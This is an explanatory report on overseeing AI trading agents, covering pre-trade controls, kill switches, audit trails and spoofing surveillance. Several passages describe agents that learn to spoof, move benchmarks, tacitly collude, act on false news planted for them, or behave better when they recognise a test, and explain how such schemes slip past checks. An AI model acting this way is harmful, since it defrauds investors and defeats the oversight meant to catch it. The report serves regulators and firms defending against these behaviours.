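The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, installed new software on its order-routing servers. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August 2012, customers' orders reactivated it. The function split each order into smaller ones but no longer detected when the original order was complete, so it kept sending more.

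In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty, the first under the Market Access Rule.

Knight needed to check a running total as well as each order, because the individual orders were small. The unwanted trades went into an internal account with a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. Staff had no procedure for such an emergency, and they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them.

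### What EU rules add

The EU's MiFID II, which has applied since 2018, regulates the trading program as well as its orders. Under its detailed rules, known as RTS 6, an investment firm must:

- test the program away from the live market, then launch it with limits on what and how much it trades
- apply price collars, maximum order sizes and limits on the number of messages it sends
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem
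- have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders
- review its programs and controls every year.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that these rules apply even when a trader approves each order, if a program chose the price, quantity or timing. They do not apply if the program only suggests an investment and a person decides on the order and places it.

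Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual review, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Another law firm, Linklaters, adds that compliance staff should have a general understanding of how the programs work, and that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. An agent that retrains after each trading day changes about 250 times between annual reviews.

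### Orders that pass every check

The bid in the table, which was the false one from the first spoofing example, passed because its price, size and cost did not distinguish it from a genuine bid. EU exchanges must also limit the ratio of unfilled orders to trades, but honest high-speed traders cancel most of their orders too, so a limit strict enough to stop most spoofers would also stop these traders.

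A deceived agent can pass the checks just as easily. In the false arrest example, 4,000 agents each sold 100 shares for about $1,900, or about $7.6 million in total. The broker's credit limits would not have stopped them, because customers selling shares they already own put little of the broker's money at risk. The broker would need a separate check to detect when many agents suddenly sell the same stock.

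Tighter size limits can reduce the profit from manipulation without removing it. The agent in the benchmark example made $50,000 by buying the full amount. If a limit cut its purchases to a quarter, its trading loss would fall to $3,125 and its gain on the benchmark to $25,000, so it would still make $21,875. The firm could instead forbid the agent to buy during the benchmark minutes whenever the firm holds a position tied to the benchmark. That would stop the scheme, but it would also block some honest trades that reduce risk.

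The self-trading check is an exception because it directly blocks a manipulative pattern, as in *TradeGauntlet*. But an exchange can apply it only if it knows that both orders have the same owner, which is harder to determine when someone uses accounts at two brokers.

### Testing an agent that keeps changing

ESMA says firms must test their programs to avoid contributing to disorderly markets or facilitating abuse. A useful test of a learning agent would need a simulated market whose traders respond to the agent's orders. The firm could run the agent with and without an outside position that profits from a price change. If the agent buys at a loss only when it has the position, the firm has found a problem before the agent can harm real investors.

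Rare behaviour can take many days of testing to find. An agent that spoofs on one day in 200 has a 61% chance of not spoofing during 100 test days. To reduce that chance to 5%, the firm would have to simulate about 600 days, even with a detector that catches every instance. A language-model agent might also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

A good test result applies only to the version that the firm tested. ESMA requires firms to test again after a material change, and says that retraining, for example, should prompt them to consider new tests. It also warns that small changes can add up.

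Suppose an agent cancels 60% of its large orders when it passes its test, and the firm will retest it if that share rises by five percentage points. Retraining adds half a point each night. If the firm compares each version with the previous night's, it never retests, and after 60 nights the agent cancels 90% of its large orders. If the firm compares each version with the last one that passed, it retests after ten nights.

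Retraining can also undo earlier training. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to financial stability, described "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network's new training completely overwrites what it had learned before. An agent trained to avoid spoofing could lose that habit in an update meant only to improve its forecasts. Hall suggested a less dangerous approach, in which a firm uses deep learning to find trading signals and then puts them into a simpler, more predictable program. The firm can test that program once and leave it unchanged, but the program will not adapt when the market changes.

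A firm that rents a language model may not control when the model changes. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), the consortium's industry and academic experts discussed how suppliers often change their products at short notice. ESMA still holds the investment firm solely responsible for a program it buys from a supplier. ESMA expects the contract to give the firm access to test records and the power to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

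### When a customer brings an outside agent

The Market Access Rule applies to the broker that sends an order to an exchange, whether a person or a program decided to place it. US retail brokers often pass share orders to a wholesale market maker, which may fill them itself, so some never reach an exchange. The rule does not require the broker to test a customer's agent or find out which model it uses.

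EU rules are stricter for firms that give clients direct electronic access, which lets clients send orders to an exchange using the firm's trading code. ESMA says the firm must ensure that these clients comply with the algorithmic trading rules, and that the firm alone is responsible if the client is not a regulated investment firm. An ordinary retail account probably doesn't count as direct electronic access, because the definition excludes clients who cannot control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market. A hedge fund's agent may therefore face far more scrutiny than thousands of retail agents running on the same model.

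FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, deals mainly with brokers' own use of AI. FINRA Rule 3110 already requires each broker to have a supervisory system suited to its business. For agents, FINRA suggests that firms consider:

- how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data
- where a person should oversee it
- how to record its actions and decisions
- how to restrict what it can do.

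It also suggests keeping prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used, because investigators would need these records to rerun a disputed decision. Ruppert warns that agents may be less predictable than ordinary supervision assumes, but says that FINRA's observations on agents create no new requirements. This advice is poorly suited to an outside agent that a customer connects, because that agent is neither the broker's employee nor its software.

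Since 2017, FINRA has required the staff mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a broker's own trading algorithms to qualify as securities traders. When an agent develops its own strategy, the closest equivalent to the designer is whoever sets its reward and runs its training, and that person may never have chosen a trade.

### Naming a person behind every agent

The AFM proposes that every agent able to place, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company answerable for it. Any agents that the agent itself creates would inherit its regulatory status. The proposal would help to identify the customer behind an agent's trades, a problem that Selig raised at the CFTC's forum. But the AFM would place responsibility on those who "design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit from" an agent. For a retail agent, that could mean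 the developer, the customer and perhaps the broker, so regulators would still have to decide which of them should be the sponsor.

The AFM wants supervisors to set accountability standards before trading agents are widely used. It also suggests using the scenario tests in RTS 6 to check whether similar models reinforce one another's trades. A single firm cannot fully run such a test because it does not have its rivals' agents, but it could run many copies of its own agent together and observe how they behave.

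Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. It also reports an October survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which 46% of participating financial firms had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they do not show how many firms let agents trade.

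### The limits of human approval

Hall argued in 2024 that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch. Hall also said that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for the difference and cannot blame a simplified explanation that turned out to be wrong.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* that relying on a "human in the loop" to approve everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic", and that regulators may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability (Breeden, 2026). Reuters reported this as a potential shift, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough (Seers, 2026).

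Arithmetic supports Breeden. A person who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 orders needs more than five and a half hours, by which time most of the prices will be out of date. People also approve things without reading them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and Nordic share prices briefly crashed.

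EU regulators later reviewed how firms check their orders, and ESMA reports that most firms had the required controls but ran them in different ways and not always robustly. In the Citigroup case, an automatic limit that the trader could not override would have worked better than another request for approval.

### Stopping many agents at once

A kill switch can stop one agent, all of a broker's agents or, in principle, every agent in a market. Breeden suggested exploring the last option, in case faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown". US exchanges already halt all share trading after a fall of 7% in the S&P 500, but those halts stop people as well as programs.

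A kill switch that stops only the agents could make a price fall worse. Suppose traders bid for 1,000 shares at each cent from $10.00 down, and agents supply 800 of every 1,000. A sale of 2,000 shares lowers the best bid to $9.98. If the switch removes the agents' bids first, the same sale lowers it to $9.90. Something similar happened in the 2010 flash crash, when many firms' trading programs paused automatically and some shares briefly traded for a penny.

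In November 2026, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A kill switch could interrupt the collusion, but it would also cut off any liquidity the agents were providing.

Some members of the Bank's consortium worried about effects outside trading, such as blocked payments if a kill switch shuts down a system. Others thought agents might act too quickly for staff to escalate a problem and decide whether to stop them. An automatic trigger would solve the speed problem, but it would also stop agents after false alarms. Cancelling an agent's orders leaves its positions open. Stopping an agent halfway through a hedge would leave its operator exposed, while selling all those positions could push prices down further.

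Firms also object to the cost of controls. In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required many futures traders to test their programs and keep their source code available for inspection. Firms complained about the expense and the risk to their trade secrets, and in 2020 the agency withdrew the proposal in favour of broader principles for exchanges. Members of the Bank's consortium noted that smaller firms may struggle to develop the necessary governance and skills quickly. ESMA accepts that firms with simple programs can test them less extensively, which reduces the cost. This may not help a small firm that rents a powerful model, because its program may be among the most complex in the market.

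A more selective kill switch could block trades that add to an agent's positions while allowing those that reduce them. Regulators could also stop only the agents that use a faulty model. To do that, they would need to know which model each agent uses, which they could not learn from a register that named only each agent's sponsor.

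## Whether surveillance catches schemes carried out by agents

A false bid can pass every check on its price, size and cost, because the signs that it is false are the sale and cancellation that follow. Surveillance software searches for such sequences after the orders reach the market. It works best against spoofing, since one set of order records contains most of the evidence. Investigators have to combine records from several organisations to find an agent that moves a benchmark or a person who feeds agents false news, and no general rule requires anyone to keep some of those records.

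### From an order record to a referral

In the first spoofing example, a false bid for 5,000 shares helped to sell 500 at a higher price. The broker and the exchange record the time of each order, sale and cancellation. Software compares the sequence with known patterns of manipulation and raises an alert. An analyst then looks at the account's other trading and the day's news, may ask the customer for an explanation, and closes the alert if there is a good one.

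If the analyst is still suspicious, the next step depends on the jurisdiction. Article 16 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation and its UK version require exchanges and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades to report suspicious orders and trades to the regulator without delay, including orders that were never filled. In the US, anti-money-laundering law requires brokers to report suspicious transactions of at least $5,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, usually within 30 days. FINRA and the exchanges also run their own surveillance and can pass cases to the SEC. The SEC and the CFTC can bring civil cases or refer cases to the Justice Department for prosecution.

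An alert shows only that an account's orders fit a pattern. To prove spoofing in the United States, investigators must also show that the trader intended to cancel the orders. The civil rules in the EU and the UK are based on effects, so order records alone can establish much more of the case.

### What the US records contain

FINRA (2026) recalls in a letter to the SEC that regulators could not fully reconstruct the order books for the day of the flash crash in May 2010. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders for US shares and options, which they finished in 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the database records when a broker receives an order, where the broker sends it, and every later change, cancellation and trade. Each firm that handles the order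 gives it an identifier, and the database links these identifiers into a single history.

US traders can use 29 exchanges, about 40 alternative trading systems and hundreds of brokers that trade with customers directly, so an exchange could receive the 5,000-share bid and have no record of the 500-share sale made elsewhere. Electronic blue sheets, an older system for requesting data from brokers, cover only completed trades. They would include the sale but not the bid, so regulators need the audit trail to investigate spoofing.

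The database received 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day. The SEC had expected it to cost about $56 million a year, but the exchanges and FINRA initially budgeted $248 million for 2025, and they budgeted $156 million for 2026.

Privacy was another complaint. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the American Securities Association, an industry group, calling the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In January 2026 the SEC approved the removal of customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Each customer still has a code, so investigators can follow one person's orders across several brokers and then ask a broker for the name, though identification now takes longer. But the codes identify customers rather than programs, so if 1,000 customers run the same agent, the database contains 1,000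 codes and nothing that links them.

The SEC asked for comments on the whole system in April 2026 and received hundreds. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, announced an overhaul in August (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). On 20 November, the SEC formally proposed to take over the database, have brokers and exchanges report largely the same data directly to the agency, and have Congress pay for it. The public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*), so the existing system remains in place for now.

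FINRA had recommended this change. It complained that as few as two groups of exchanges could veto important decisions, and that the database still had no permanent funding model eleven years after the first proposal for one. The SEC's plan would preserve the information that spoofing investigations need, but it would make the database depend on a budget that Congress could cut.

Under the proposal, firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, so two brokers' clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds. Coscia's programs usually cancelled their large orders within milliseconds. If a similar agent traded through two brokers, investigators might be unable to tell from the brokers' records alone whether the sale or the cancellation came first, and would then have to rely on the exchanges' records.

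### Records in the UK and the EU

The UK and the EU have no single database that tracks every order from start to finish. Exchanges keep their own order records for five years and must give them to the regulator on request, and investment firms report completed trades by the end of the next working day. Holland (2025), in *Composing the future*, said the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) receives over 8 billion transaction reports a year and 400 million order-book messages a day.

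In the EU, a national regulator mainly sees orders on its own country's exchanges, but a trader can place a false bid for a share in one country and sell the share in another. A 2024 law requires some national regulators to set up a system for sharing order data.

### What a spoofing alert measures

FINRA's rule against disruptive trading describes a typical pattern:

1. A trader enters several limit orders on one side of the order book at different prices.
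2. The level of supply or demand in the market changes.
3. The trader enters an order on the other side, and somebody fills it.
4. The trader cancels the original orders.

Surveillance software measures the features of such a pattern. In the example, the bid was ten times the size of the sale, the best bid rose by one cent between the two orders, and the cancellation followed the sale. An honest market maker could produce the same numbers once by withdrawing a bid because the price had moved, so FINRA's rule applies only when the pattern is frequent.

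FINRA's *Potential Manipulation Report* gives firms monthly feedback on "exceptions", which are episodes in their order flow that matched one of two patterns. One is layering, which is spoofing with orders at several prices. The other is cross-market quote spoofing, in which a trader uses a quote on one market to get a better price on another. A firm that receives an exception still has to find out whether the trading has an innocent explanation.

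### Ninety true alerts and ten thousand false ones

Manipulation is rare compared with ordinary trading, so most of the traders that even a very good detector flags will be honest. Suppose a market has 10 million order episodes, of which 100 are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of the manipulative episodes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 manipulative episodes and about 10,000 honest ones.

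| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | About 10,000 | About 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | About 9,989,900 | About 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only one alert in 112 is true. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert would need about 42 working weeks to review them all. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alerts to about 1,000, but still only one alert in 12 would be true.

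Grouping alerts by account makes a manipulative agent much easier to identify. If one agent carried out all 100 manipulative episodes, its account would have about 90 alerts, while an honest account with 100 episodes would average 0.1. The analyst has to allow for how much each account trades, because an honest market maker with a million episodes would have about 1,000 false alerts.

Grouping would not help if 100 customers ran agents on the same faulty model and each agent spoofed once. No account would have more than one true alert. The analyst could see the connection only by knowing which model each customer used.

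FINRA (2025) found that some brokers' surveillance was too narrow to catch even familiar schemes. Some firms set their alert thresholds too high or too low to be useful, or did not reconsider the thresholds when their business changed. Others reviewed alerts late or with too few trained staff. Some also did not look for patterns over several days, across customers or across types of alert. Those last failings matter most for retail agents, since similar programs in many accounts could cause harm without any one customer's trading looking unusual.

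### How well detectors perform

Accuracy is the share of all episodes that a detector classifies correctly, and it can be very misleading. The detector in the example is 99.9% accurate. One that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate, because it would be wrong about only 100 episodes in 10 million. Researchers therefore use other measures:

- precision = true alerts / all alerts
- recall = true alerts / all manipulative episodes
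- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The example detector has a recall of 0.9 but a precision of 0.009, which gives it an F1 of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a research project at Stevens Institute of Technology, Koduru simulated a market with spoofers, trend followers, traders who estimated the asset's value, and traders who placed random orders. A Q-learning detector used price change, the imbalance between buy and sell orders, volatility, and cancellation rate to look for spoofing. It was about 99% accurate but had an F1 score of 0, because spoofing was so rare that the detector had learned to classify almost everything as normal.

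A detector based on GPT-4 also had an F1 of 0 because it never identified any spoofing. It was given a written description of the market at a single moment and signs of spoofing to look for, and it answered yes or no. Koduru attributes the failure to a lack of context, since a single snapshot cannot show an order, a sale and a cancellation in sequence. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the test does not show how a current model would do with the full sequence.

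Warlick reported 99.9% accuracy for two other detectors, but that figure has the same weakness because it does not show how many spoofs they caught. The experimenters ran all of these tests in simulated markets, where they knew which trader was the spoofer, and used no real, labelled cases.

Real labels are hard to obtain because the only confirmed spoofs in market records are those that investigators have caught. A researcher who relies on these records must count every undiscovered spoof as honest trading, so a detector that finds a new kind of scheme is scored as raising a false alarm. Manipulators can also adapt to a detector once it is in use, so a good result on old cases may not last.

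Regulators have disclosed little about how well their detectors perform. FINRA announced in *Deep Learning* (2022) that it had moved most of its manipulation surveillance to deep learning, which it said made data more digestible and the program more efficient and flexible. In 2024 the FCA held a Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint, where firms tested AI models that might find complex abuse and reduce false alarms. Holland, the FCA's director of market oversight, said the event led to positive collaborations, but he gave no detection rates. He also warned that a machine may miss behaviour that an analyst would recognise as deceptive, and said firms remain responsible for their models.

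The closest thing to a field result is FINRA's experience with "mini-manipulation", in which a trader moves a share price to benefit an options position. According to Markets Media's *Finra Taps AI to Stop Mini Manipulation*, the SEC discussed the practice as early as 1978, but FINRA found few violations for many years. After FINRA redesigned its surveillance systems, it began to receive more and more alerts. This suggests that the older systems had missed suspicious trading, but it does not show how many of the alerts were correct.

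### Regulators' tools and staff

Better detectors are of limited use if an agency has too few people to investigate what they find. The CFTC lost many employees in 2025. Selig (2026), in *Opening Statement of U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Chairman Michael S. Selig*, told Congress in April that he was working to reinvigorate the enforcement division and upgrade its surveillance tools. In a speech attached to that statement, enforcement director David Miller said the division would hire more staff, listed manipulation and spoofing among its priorities, and called the exchanges "a critical line of defense".

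Selig has since said that the agency is building AI to police its markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported on 4 December that other agencies were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. Monitoring exposures could help find manipulated benchmarks, because the manipulator profits from a position outside the market where the trades take place. Monitoring communications is less promising, since agents can manipulate a market without anyone discussing it.

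Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren said that SEC cases against brokers had fallen by almost 30% in 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, *At Hearing with SEC Chair Atkins, Warren Calls Out Trump Administration*, 2026). SEC Chair Atkins rejected her premise and said the agency had not yet released its own figures. Warren's number covers all kinds of misconduct by brokers, so it is weak evidence about manipulation.

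### False orders

An agent that learns to spoof is likely to do so often, as Coscia's programs did, and so leave investigators plenty of evidence. For US shares, the audit trail contains every order, change and cancellation they need to compare the agent's large and small orders, even if the agent uses several exchanges and brokers.

The audit trail does not cover futures or most crypto trading. If someone placed false orders for a stock index future and profited by selling a fund that tracks the same index, investigators would have to match the futures exchange's records with the audit trail. On a crypto exchange outside the regulators' reach, investigators might have no order records at all.

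Existing alerts are also poorly suited to detecting some learned strategies. An alert triggered by cancellations would miss the episodes in which Cartea and colleagues' strategy profits from a filled order.

### Benchmark trades

The benchmark agent's orders all fill, so there are no cancellations to trigger an alert. Comparing the agent's purchases with its swaps reveals the evidence of manipulation.

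Suppose a fund buys heavily during the benchmark minutes on 57 of the 60 days when it holds swaps tied to the benchmark, but on only one of the 20 days when it holds none. The pattern is strong, but the exchange cannot see it without the swap records. The fund has both its trading and swap records, and the CFTC can obtain them because US firms must report their swaps to central databases.

FINRA's *Manipulative Trading* advises brokers to look for schemes that involve trades in different products, such as mini-manipulation, but a broker can do so only if it handles both trades.

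Even trades identified from the combined records can have an honest explanation, since a fund that wants to keep its exposure to a commodity after a swap settles has good reason to buy at the benchmark price. That would not explain the purchases in this example, because the agent soon sells them at a loss. Surveillance can therefore produce strong evidence that the purchases served to move the benchmark, but not of what the people at the fund intended.

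### False news aimed at agents

In the false arrest example, the 4,000 agents' sales were genuine, so their broker may have no reason to report them as suspicious. The attacker's broker sees a customer sell 50,000 borrowed shares and buy them back at a profit, which many honest short sellers also do.

A regulator with the audit trail can find the accounts that sold shortly before the false report and bought soon afterwards. If 40 accounts did so, that incident alone would not identify the attacker, but an account that had sold short just before five different false reports would be much easier to pick out.

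Investigators already use this approach against people who deceive human investors. FINRA describes schemes in which criminals use text messages and social media groups to persuade victims to buy shares in small companies, while other accounts sell as the price rises. It has also seen criminals take over victims' accounts and buy the shares themselves. The sellers often hold their shares through foreign omnibus accounts, which pool many customers' holdings under one name, so even the audit trail does not directly identify the person who profited.

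The text the agent read is harder to recover than the trades. The attacker may have deleted the web page, or the false report may have been in text that only software could read, in which case an analyst who visited the page might see nothing unusual. The agent's record would show what it read, but an exchange does not have that record and the broker may not either.

### Coordination without messages

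Agents that have learned to hold back from competing are the hardest to detect. Their orders appear in the audit trail but look ordinary. In the earlier example, each agent bought 350 shares when a competitive agent would have bought 400. An analyst who sees a 350-share order cannot tell that a competitive agent would have bought more, because that depends on the asset's true value and what information the agent had.

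Familiar warning signs would not help much, because software for detecting prearranged trading looks for accounts that trade with each other or share an owner, and these agents don't trade with each other or have a common owner.

If the agents punish each other after sharp price moves, their order records would contain some trace of it, but honest traders also change their behaviour after such moves. A better test would be to disturb the agents in a simulation, as Dou and colleagues did, but the firms would have to hand over working copies of them.

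### Which records identify an agent

Investigators who know that a program chose a trade can look for the program's records, but most of the useful information about a retail agent is outside the market's databases.

| Record | Who is likely to have it | Must anyone keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, changes and cancellations | Exchanges and brokers; the audit trail for US shares and options | Yes |
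| Customer's name | Broker | Yes |
| A mark showing that a program made the decision | EU and UK regulators; some futures exchanges | For some programs |
| Model and version | Customer, broker or developer | No general duty for retail agents |
| Prompts, news items and written reasoning | Customer, broker or developer | No general duty for retail agents |
| Changes to the program | Operator or developer | EU investment firms must record material changes |

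In the EU and the UK, when an algorithm within an investment firm makes an investment decision, the transaction report identifies that algorithm by its own code. If a retail customer's outside agent makes the decision, the report identifies the customer instead. CME Group, the largest US futures exchange operator, requires orders to be marked as manual or automated, but the mark does not show whether an automated order came from a simple written rule or a language model.

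The SEC describes a database that records what happens to each order for US shares, but not how the customer decided to place it. Robinhood can fill part of this gap because it knows which orders came from its separate agentic accounts, but the account alone does not show which model chose a particular trade.

FINRA's advice on keeping prompts and outputs applies to brokers' own AI. An outside agent's conversation with its owner may exist only on the owner's computer and the developer's servers.

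Suppose an investigator asks three months later why 4,000 agents sold after the false arrest report. The broker can supply the orders, but some customers have deleted their conversations and the developer kept its logs for only 30 days. The investigator may know who profited but be unable to show which text caused the sales.

Storing these records should be manageable. If each of the almost 30 million daily uses of Robinhood's tools required 100 kilobytes of text, the records would total about 3 terabytes a day, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Privacy is a stronger objection, because people may tell an agent about their debts, health or family while discussing their savings. Brokers or developers could keep the logs themselves and give investigators only those they request for a particular trade, much as brokers now do with customers' names.
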